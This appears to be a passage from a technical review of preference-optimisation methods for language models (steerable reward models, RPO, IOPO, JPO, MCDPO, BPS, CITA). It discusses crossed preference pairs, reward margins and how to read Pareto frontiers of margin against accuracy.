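To measure steering, the researchers reversed the labels on a share of the examples and checked how often the model followed the reversed preference on new pairs. Ideally, this rate equals the share of labels reversed. The table shows the average difference between the two on PKU-SafeRLHF, so lower is better. All four versions used the same base model, data and example format.

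| Training loss | Finite best gap? | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | No | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| New loss, no penalty | No | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| New loss, fixed penalty | Yes | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| New loss, penalty weaker with more examples | Yes | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

A scorer that followed the reversed preference half the time, regardless of the examples, would have an error of 0.27. The two versions without a penalty did barely better. Limiting the margin therefore seems to have helped the model use its examples, which is evidence that an unlimited margin can do some harm by itself.

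The simple account of IPO does not predict this result, because capping the gaps should not change their signs. One possible explanation is that a finite target narrows the gap on pairs that the model already separates widely without the examples, while still widening it on pairs where the model needs them. But the penalty also changes how the model learns its evidence scores, and the researchers do not report the size of the gaps, so the smaller margin may not be the reason for the improvement. A tighter limit was also not always better, since the smallest penalty weight they compared on human-written moral dilemmas, 0.1, gave the best match.

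When every label was reversed in two datasets about safety, helpfulness and honesty, the steerable model's accuracy on the reversed labels rose with the number of examples and reached 89 per cent. Conventional reward models couldn't adapt to the reversed labels. On RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, adding 64 examples to the prompt lowered one conventional model's accuracy from 70.2 to 67.8 per cent, while the steerable model's accuracy rose from 60.5 per cent with one example to 70.8 per cent with 64. The model therefore had to learn during training how to use the information in its prompt.

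### Reversing the constraints a response broke

Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO), by Huang and colleagues, changes the training data instead. Suppose a prompt asks for stress tips in fewer than 200 words, ending with a question. Response A has 150 words and no question, and response B has 250 words and ends with a question. Each breaks one constraint, so neither deserves to be the chosen response. RPO rewrites the prompt to suit each of them:

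- Under "fewer than 200 words, and do not end with a question", A is chosen and B is rejected.
- Under "at least 200 words, and end with a question", B is chosen and A is rejected.

The result is a crossed pair. For each of its two prompts, the loss is

−log σ( m − γg ),

where m is the usual DPO margin under the rewritten prompt and g is the number of constraints on which the responses differ, here two. The target margin γg asks for a wider gap when the responses differ more.

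Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on Multi-IF and on SysBench, which measures how well a model follows a system prompt over a five-turn conversation.

| Training | SysBench | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 66.6 |
| DPO | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| RPO, γ = 0 | 65.5 | 68.1 |
| RPO, γ = 0.05 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| RPO, γ = 0.2 | 65.1 | 69.6 |

Without a target margin, more than half of RPO's gain over DPO remained on both tests, so that share comes from reversing the constraints. Raising the target further had no consistent effect. The amount of training data doesn't explain RPO's advantage, although its main run used 20,000 pairs and DPO's used 5,000. With 5,000 pairs, RPO still satisfied 83.5 per cent of SysBench's constraints, against 80.6 for DPO, and training DPO on 20,000 pairs did not improve its results.

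The reward margin also grew faster under RPO than under DPO, and instruction following improved more. This makes sense because RPO trains on both sides of its crossed pairs, so its margin approximates t, while DPO's margin can contain any amount of c.

Wang and colleagues' mechanical reversals, which resemble RPO's, performed much worse than BPS, but they made up only about a sixth of the training pairs. RPO builds both sides from every pair of responses, so the two sides are evenly balanced. Huang and colleagues did not test crossed pairs, so we can't tell whether mechanical reversals would have matched BPS with an even balance.

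### Comparing one response under two prompts

Input-Output Preference Optimization (IOPO) puts both sides of a crossed pair into a single comparison. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, compare two groups. For the bullet-point example, the first group contains A with "exactly two" and B with "exactly three", and the second contains B with "exactly two" and A with "exactly three". The loss rewards the model for giving the matched group a higher total score than the mismatched one. The difference between the totals is

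[ r(two, A) + r(three, B) ] − [ r(two, B) + r(three, A) ] = d_a − d_b = 2t,

so the loss is −log σ(2t). The common part cancels completely, and a model cannot lower this loss by favouring A everywhere.

The loss doesn't penalise a common part either. A model with c at 3 and t at 1 ranks the pair wrongly under "exactly three", yet its IOPO loss is only about 0.13. DPO on both sides of the same pair would give an average loss of 1.07 and lower c. IOPO therefore teaches the model to respond to the instruction, but it may not correct a preference that an earlier stage of training made too strong.

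Zhang and colleagues also trained with each half of the comparison alone. One version compared two responses under one prompt, which amounts to DPO on both sides of the crossed pairs. The other compared one response under two prompts. The table shows the share of IFEval prompts on which the model met every instruction under strict scoring.

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 74.3% |
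| DPO on one-sided pairs | 52.7% | 71.5% |
| Two responses, one prompt (crossed pairs) | 56.7% | 77.9% |
| One response, two prompts | 55.1% | 77.3% |
| IOPO | 59.9% | 78.2% |

One-sided DPO made Llama worse than before preference training, while DPO on crossed pairs made it better. Most of Llama's improvement came with the change in data. IOPO's loss function added only 0.3 points for Llama, but 3.2 for Qwen. The comparison is imperfect because the one-sided set also used different rejected responses, which a language model had deliberately written to be worse. On the other benchmarks, IOPO's lead over one-sided DPO was smaller, mostly between 1 and 3 points.

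The crossed pairs may contain errors because of how they were made. A language model revised, added or deleted constraints in each prompt to make the original response fail, then wrote a new response to the new prompt. If the new prompt only adds a constraint, the new response may also satisfy the old prompt, in which case there is no reason to reject it there. Deleting a constraint normally can't make a correct response fail. The model checked the finished groups, which may have removed some of these cases. IOPO also needs about twice as much memory as DPO because it scores four combinations of prompt and response instead of two.

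### Comparing answers to different requests

Joint Preference Optimization (JPO) also uses more than one prompt, but it compares responses to different requests. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, asked annotators which of two responses better answered its own request. In one comparison, a user had asked why a dog without fleas kept scratching, and the assistant suggested dry skin and a bath. Another user had asked for a chilli recipe, and the assistant replied that it had no experience of cooking. Each response had lost to another answer to the same request, but the annotator preferred the dog answer because it at least addressed the question.

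The loss has the same form as DPO's, but it uses the joint probability of the request and response instead of the probability of the response given the request. When the two requests are the same, the loss reduces to DPO's.

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with JPO had a higher win rate against reference answers than one trained with DPO, by 5.2 percentage points on summarisation and 3.3 points on open-ended dialogue. JPO had twice as many comparisons as DPO in the main runs, but it still led by 4.2 points on summarisation when both had the same amount of data. ChatGPT supplied the training preferences and judged the results, which could favour a method that fits those preferences closely.

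This shows that judgments of how well a response fits its request can improve a model's answers, but it is weak evidence about switching. JPO compares the dog answer under the dog question with the chilli answer under the chilli question, and never scores either answer under the other question. A scorer that favored direct, helpful-sounding text regardless of the request could get many such comparisons right. The joint probability also includes the probability of the request, so training can lower the loss by making one request more likely without changing either response. To teach switching, the annotators would need to compare the same response under two instructions. The loss allows such comparisons, but randomly matching requests rarely produces them.

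### Telling the model which quality won

Image generation tests opposed preferences more clearly, because one image may be more attractive while another matches the text prompt better. A single label has to favour one of them. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* with MCDPO, which gives the model a list of outcomes, one per criterion, along with the prompt.

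If image A is more attractive and image B matches the prompt better, MCDPO trains with A as the chosen image under the condition "win on attractiveness, lose on match" and with B as the chosen image under "lose on attractiveness, win on match". Each pair of images therefore becomes a crossed pair, with the list of wins and losses in place of an instruction. To generate an image, the user asks for a win on the qualities they care about.

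Jang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on equal-sized subsets of a dataset of human preferences. The table shows the average win rate against the original model on six automatic measures. In a conflicting pair, neither image was better on every quality.

| Training pairs | DPO | MCDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| Conflicting only | 59.0% | 77.0% |
| Conflict-free only | 78.7% | – |

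DPO performed worst when trained on the conflicting pairs, while MCDPO trained on those pairs outperformed DPO trained on random ones. The conflicting pairs therefore hurt or helped depending on whether the model was given the preference that applied. Four of the six measures also supplied training labels, but MCDPO's advantage also held on the other two.

Part of MCDPO's gain comes from the new components it adds to the model and from its initial supervised stage. A version with these components and extended supervised training, but no preference loss, scored 73.2 per cent. Removing the conflicting pairs also helped DPO almost as much as conditioning on the outcomes did.

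The experiments also showed that a large margin can interfere with learning. The model learned attractiveness easily, and once this had produced a wide margin on a pair, the loss was nearly flat and the model learned little from that pair about matching the prompt. Jang and colleagues countered this by randomly hiding some of the outcomes during training. This lowered the win rate for attractiveness from about 96 to 92 per cent, but raised the win rate for matching the prompt from about 49 to 58 per cent.

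The same thing could happen in one-sided DPO. If the common part quickly produces a large margin, the updates become tiny and the instruction-dependent part almost stops growing too. A cap on the margin wouldn't prevent this, because the common part could reach the cap by itself. Hiding the easy feature would prevent it, as would adding pairs in which that feature points to the wrong response.

### Unnatural prompts and weaker preferences

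Training on reversed preferences usually requires synthetic prompts, which are often wrong or odd. Huang and colleagues checked 500 reversed constraints by hand and found that 8.4 per cent were unacceptable and another 2.4 per cent had no opposite. For example, the language model reversed "end with an exclamation mark" to "end with a period", although the opposite is to end with anything else. It also reversed "use at least one metaphor" to "use a maximum of one", but a response with exactly one metaphor satisfies both. An instruction to write for high school girls has no clear opposite.

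Even a logically correct reversal can be an instruction nobody would give. For example, one constraint required the model to clarify the topic so that users would understand how it rated their work, and the reversed version required it to be vague so that they would not. A model trained on many such prompts may learn to reverse its usual preference when the wording is strange, which would not help with ordinary requests.

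Learning to switch preferences can also weaken the original one. Mechanical reversals weakened it slightly in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The steerable reward model was about 10 points less accurate with a single example than a conventional model with none. MCDPO matched text prompts slightly less well than DPO (57.6 against 60.4 per cent), and asking it for a good match and nothing else recovered only half of the difference. But RPO left Llama's scores on mathematics and programming almost unchanged, so the loss isn't inevitable.

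### Preferences that should not reverse

Some preferences should stay the same whatever the instruction. If a user asks for help poisoning someone, a refusal (A) should score above a working method (B) under both "be cautious" and "be as helpful as possible". Both gaps, c + t and c − t, should be positive, so the common part, c, must be larger than the instruction-dependent part, t. A bullet-count instruction requires the opposite. A developer who tried to increase t on every pair would make the model less safe.

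The steerable reward model can also follow harmful preferences. Its 89 per cent accuracy on reversed labels includes cases in which the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest response. Hong and colleagues warn that someone could use such examples to steer the model towards harmful behaviour. They recommend restricting who can supply examples, monitoring for misuse, and keeping safety filters that work regardless of the preference the model infers.

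A developer can also build the exception into the data, as BPS does by leaving out unsafe near misses. A stronger measure would be to include pairs in which the instruction changes and the label doesn't. Training on the refusal as the chosen response under both instructions gives the loss

−log σ(c + t) − log σ(c − t),

which, for any given c, is lowest when t is 0. One-sided data are then the right data, because the aim is a preference that no instruction can reverse.

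Deciding which pairs belong in that group is difficult. An instruction to refuse only clear dangers, like the one in Wanaskar and colleagues' safety test for CITA, should change the answer to a borderline question about medicines but not the answer to a request for a poison. JPO's comparisons across requests raise a similar problem. Bansal and colleagues' example compares an answer about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi. Annotators may favour the cooking answer because the request is harmless, whatever the quality of the two responses, so the label could teach the model to prefer harmless requests instead of better ways of handling harmful ones.

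## What plotting margin against accuracy shows

When a developer tries several training methods, the model with the largest margin is often not the most accurate. Developers commonly compare the models by plotting margin against accuracy to see which come closest to having both. The plot can also show whether a model has become worse at following changed instructions, depending on which measure of accuracy the developer uses.

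### Pareto dominance and the frontier

One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of tested models that no other tested model dominates. Suppose a developer has four models and wants one with a large margin and high accuracy.

| Model | Margin | Accuracy | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 90% | Yes |
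| Q | 4 | 85% | Yes |
| R | 3 | 80% | No |
| S | 4 | 82% | No |

Model Q dominates R because it has a larger margin and higher accuracy. It also dominates S, which has the same margin but lower accuracy. P is more accurate than Q but has a smaller margin, so neither dominates the other and both are on the frontier.

The developer could instead combine the two numbers into a single score, but would first have to decide how many points of accuracy a unit of margin is worth. At 1 point per unit, P scores 92 and Q scores 89. At 4 points per unit, Q scores 101 and P scores 98. No rate is obviously right, because the size of a margin depends on β, on the reference model and on whether the score averages over tokens. The developer can find the frontier without choosing a rate, since Q is a better choice than R or S at any rate above zero.

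Dominance depends only on which of two numbers is larger, so halving every margin leaves the frontier unchanged. Halving the margins of only some models can change it, as can putting models with different values of β, or different reference models, on the same plot.

The analysis above treats a larger margin as better. Developers usually do too, and the plot can show them what they give up by pursuing one.

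### The same four models with two kinds of accuracy

The BPS experiment is a good test case because Wang and colleagues scored four models on the same 146 crossed pairs. The models differed only in what the team added to the forward pairs: nothing, duplicates of some forward pairs, mechanically reversed pairs, or BPS's reversed pairs.

| Training | Original-side margin | Original-side accuracy | Reversed-side accuracy |
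|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pairs only | 0.541 | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Duplicated forward pairs | 0.517 | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Mechanical reversals | 0.213 | 95.9% | 32.9% |
| BPS | 0.293 | 100.0% | 62.3% |

In the plot of margin against original-side accuracy, the forward-only model has the largest margin and the BPS model has the highest accuracy, so both are on the frontier. The forward-only model dominates the one trained on duplicates, and both frontier models dominate the one trained on mechanical reversals. But the accuracies of the two frontier models differ by only one pair in 146, so a developer who saw only this plot would have little reason not to pick the forward-only model for its larger margin.

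The frontier contains the same two models when reversed-side accuracy is on the vertical axis, but they are now 55.5 points (81 pairs) apart. BPS still dominates mechanical reversals, so the smallest margin is not the best for switching.

On the original side, a developer should prefer the forward-only model if a unit of margin is worth more than about 2.8 points of accuracy, but on the reversed side it would have to be worth more than 224 points.

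On the original-side plot, BPS can look worse than forward-only training. On the pairs that Kimi wrote, both models had an original-side accuracy of 99.3 per cent, but the forward-only model had the larger margin, 0.854 against 0.663, so it dominated BPS. The same thing happened on the Gemini pairs with one of the three training seeds, when BPS also got one pair wrong. In both cases BPS was more than 50 points more accurate on the reversed side.

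The conflict on the reversed-side plot also depends on measuring the margin only under the original prompt. Averaging the margins from both sides leaves only the instruction-dependent part, t, which is about 0.15 for BPS and between 0.08 and 0.10 for the other three models. BPS then has the largest margin as well as the highest accuracy on each side, so it is the only model on the frontier.

BPS is also the only model on the frontier if the developer plots the two accuracies against each other. Among these four models, better reversed-side accuracy comes with a smaller original-side margin but not with lower original-side accuracy. A developer who wants both preferences in the right order can therefore choose BPS without losing accuracy on either side.

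### Training margin and later turns of a conversation

Most developers don't have crossed pairs, so they are more likely to compare the margin in the training log with a benchmark score. The next table makes that comparison for Multi-IF, the test with three-turn conversations. The untrained model has a margin of zero because it is its own reference model.

| Training | Training margin | Multi-IF, turn 1 | Multi-IF, turn 3 |
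|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85.7 | 69.5 |
| Forward pairs only | 10.71 | 87.2 | 66.1 |
| Shuffled prompts | 6.71 | 87.6 | 68.3 |
| Mechanical reversals | 2.81 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| BPS | 4.33 | 87.9 | 70.5 |

Three models are on the frontier for turn 3: forward-only, shuffled prompts and BPS. Among these three, margin and score seem to conflict, since the score rises from 66.1 to 68.3 to 70.5 as the margin falls from 10.71 to 6.71 to 4.33. The pattern doesn't continue to smaller margins. BPS dominates both mechanical reversals and the untrained model, so here too the smallest margin is not the best.

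The same three models are on the frontier for turn 1, but their scores differ by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.3 on turn 3. A developer who tested single-turn prompts would again see almost no loss of accuracy from a large margin. On IFBench, the forward-only model dominates the one trained with shuffled prompts, so only forward-only and BPS remain on the frontier.

These training margins are harder to compare than the margins on crossed pairs, because each is an average over a different set of training pairs. About 16 per cent of the BPS pairs are reversed, while the forward-only set has no reversed pairs. A model usually has smaller margins on reversed pairs, so including them lowers the average even if the model stays the same.

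On the held-out Gemini pairs, the forward-only model's reversed-side margin was negative and about 65 per cent as large as its original-side margin. If the same ratio held for the training pairs, a rough calculation gives the forward-only model a margin of about 7.8 on the BPS mixture instead of 10.71. That change alone would close almost half of the gap between the two models' training margins.

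The training logs also seem to exaggerate the difference. The forward-only margin was 2.5 times the BPS margin in the logs, but 1.8 times on the held-out pairs. Response length may explain some of this discrepancy, since the held-out margins are averages per token and the training margins are for whole responses. Wang and colleagues treat the training curves only as a diagnostic, because data mix, response length and the course of optimisation can all affect them.

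### The frontier in the CITA paper

In an appendix on the search for CITA's training settings, Wanaskar and colleagues plot a Pareto frontier for 13 training runs. The horizontal axis is the reward margin, and the vertical axis is ordinary preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward. The safe response is the right one in every pair, so neither axis measures switching.

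The researchers selected a run with a margin of 7.5 and an accuracy of 89 per cent. Two other runs reached margins of 9.9 and 10.1, but their accuracies were only 87 and 86 per cent. The conflict the plot shows is therefore between margin and accuracy on the usual side.

The loss on held-out pairs was 0.33 for the selected run and 0.51 and 0.61 for the two runs with larger margins. A misranked pair adds more to the loss when its gap is wide, so these two runs probably misranked pairs by wider gaps. Their average margins could still rise while accuracy fell if the gaps on correctly ranked pairs grew faster.

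Wanaskar and colleagues go further and say that the two runs with the largest margins over-specialised and switched less well, while the selected run switched best. This would be useful evidence, since all the runs used the same preference data, but the paper gives no switching scores for individual runs. The search also changed β, the KL weight, the learning rate and the weight decay together, so the scores alone could not show that the margin caused the difference. The margin is also multiplied by β, which ranged from about 0.09 to 0.15, so the same change in log odds could give one run a margin two-thirds larger than another's.

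The paper's separate experiment with β does report switching scores, and they undermine the case for choosing a model from this frontier. Two models from that experiment, with β at 0.15 and 0.20, dominate the selected run on margin and accuracy but have lower switching scores on ECLIPTICA.

The next table shows which of the four models in the β experiment are on the frontier under four choices of axes. Margin ÷ β is the average change in log odds.

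| Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Values of β on the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Preference accuracy | 0.20 |
| Margin | ECLIPTICA score | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 |
| Margin ÷ β | Preference accuracy | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 |
| Margin ÷ β | ECLIPTICA score | 0.05, 0.10 |

Plotting margin against preference accuracy shows no conflict, because one model is best on both. Plotting margin against the ECLIPTICA score does show a conflict, because the models with the largest margins don't have the best scores. But dividing the margin by β changes which models are part of this conflict, and the model at β = 0.10 then dominates the one at β = 0.20. The β experiment therefore supports a conflict between margin and switching only if the developer accepts margins at different values of β as comparable.

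The KL weight experiment shows no conflict between reward margin and ECLIPTICA score, because one of the six models has the highest of both.

Other appendices plot the margin, accuracy and loss during training, again without switching scores. From these curves, Wanaskar and colleagues argue that a large margin gives a model "headroom" to change its answer when the instruction reverses the preference. A large instruction-dependent part of the margin would help the model change its answer, but a large common part, like that of the forward-only model in the BPS experiment, would make the change harder.

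They also suggest two warning signs. A margin that jumps while accuracy stays flat may mean the model is collapsing into one way of responding, and high accuracy with a flat margin may mean it will switch only weakly when the instruction changes. Neither sign is reliable, because the margin can keep growing after accuracy levels off whether or not the model is still learning to use the instruction.

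### How to run a sound comparison

A better analysis would first score every model on the same crossed pairs, all held out from training, and report the two sides separately. The kinds of pair matter as well as the number. When the new prompt changed the required format, BPS raised reversed-side accuracy from 2.2 to 71.4 per cent. When it changed the question, BPS raised accuracy from 60 to 100 per cent, but on only ten pairs. A test made up mostly of changed questions would therefore show a much smaller gap between the two models.

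To put the margins on a common scale, every score should also use the same reference model and β, even if the models were trained with different values, and should treat response length the same way. The simplest solution is to plot the change in log odds from one fixed model. A developer who also wants to know what users would see needs another measure, such as how often each model's written answers follow the instruction.

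To separate the effect of the margin from that of the data, researchers would have to vary each while holding the other fixed. One set of runs would use the same data but change the target margin, β and the length of training. Meng and colleagues varied the target margin this way in SimPO, but without reversing any instructions. If reversed-side accuracy fell as the margin grew, no matter which setting widened it, that would be evidence that the margin itself does harm. If accuracy fell with only some settings, something else about those settings would be the more likely cause.

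Another set of runs would compare models with the same margin but different training data. The forward-only model in the BPS experiment started with a margin of zero and ended at 0.541, so at some point it must have had roughly the 0.293 that BPS reached. A reversed-side accuracy near 62 per cent at that point would suggest that the later growth in the margin lowered the accuracy, while a figure near 7 per cent would suggest that the one-sided data did.

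Results from Multi-IF hint at how margin and accuracy are related. The forward-only model's score on the third turn fell from 69.5 to 66.7 by step 60 and to 66.1 by step 100, so more than four-fifths of the drop came in the first 60 steps. This is weak evidence, because Multi-IF doesn't test reversed preferences directly and the margin may also have grown fastest early in training.

Researchers should repeat each setting with several random seeds. Whether BPS was on the original-side frontier depended on a single pair and changed from seed to seed, but its lead on the reversed side was more than 50 points with every seed.

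Each point on the plot also needs an interval. A bootstrap can provide one by repeatedly drawing a new set of test pairs at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the results. The share of draws in which a model stays on the frontier shows how secure its place is. Wang and colleagues used a bootstrap to compare reversed-side margins. BPS raised the margin by 0.360 over forward-only training, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.293 to 0.435. On the Kimi pairs, its lead over mechanical reversals was much smaller, at 0.066, but the interval from 0.043 to 0.095 still excluded zero. Intervals from a single pair of models account for chance in the choice of test pairs but not in training, so the extra seeds are still needed.

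With many runs, some will reach the frontier by luck. A developer can correct for this by using half of the crossed pairs to find the frontier and the other half to report the performance of the models on it.

These experiments need not take much compute for a small model. Each main training run in the BPS experiment took about 0.2 hours on eight graphics processors. Three values of β, three target margins, two data mixtures and three seeds would make 54 runs, or about 11 hours of training on the same processors. Saving the model at several points in each run would allow the comparison over training time with little extra computation, although testing all the saved models would take longer.

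### Trade-offs that another model can remove

A frontier describes only the models that someone has tried. If Wang and colleagues had stopped after testing mechanical reversals, the mechanical-reversal model would have been on the frontier for margin and reversed-side accuracy. The plot would then have suggested that raising reversed-side accuracy from 7 to 33 per cent required losing about 60 per cent of the original-side margin. BPS reached 62 per cent accuracy while losing about 46 per cent of the margin, so most of the apparent tradeoff came from the weaker method.

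A frontier also can't show why its models differ. The forward-only and BPS models differed in both margin and training data, and their points on the plot would be the same whether the margins or the data caused the difference in switching.

Hong and colleagues give an example of a frontier that moves when the training method changes. They tested their steerable reward model on harmless and harmful requests from the safety questions in RM-Bench. The model should score an answer higher for harmless requests and a refusal higher for harmful ones. The researchers varied the proportions of labelled examples of each kind in the prompt. As the share of examples favouring an answer rose, accuracy rose on harmless requests and fell on harmful ones.

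To compare whole frontiers, they used the hypervolume, which is the area of the region that the frontier models match or beat. For example, if one setting scores 0.9 on harmless requests and 0.6 on harmful ones, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8, the hypervolume is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.68.

The highest possible value is 1, for a model that is always right on both. The measure suits two accuracies because they share a fixed scale. It would work less well for margin and accuracy, because a margin has no upper limit and rescaling it would change the area.

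With 32 examples in the prompt, a model trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss had a hypervolume of 0.93. Adding a penalty that keeps the margin finite raised this to 0.99 with the same base model and training data, so the penalized model lost very little accuracy on either kind of request. Hypervolume also rose with more examples, and it was higher for a model built on Qwen3-4B than for one built on Llama-3.2-3B. Much of the apparent conflict between answering and refusing therefore came from the choice of model and loss.

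A trade-off is unavoidable, though, when two users want opposite things from the same pair of responses and the prompt doesn't identify which user is asking. A scorer that ranks the pair correctly for one user ranks it wrongly for the other, so its two accuracies can't add up to more than 100 per cent. Crossed pairs have no such limit, because the instruction specifies which preference applies. The BPS model's accuracies on the two sides already add up to 162 per cent, and nothing in the data prevents a better model from reaching 200.
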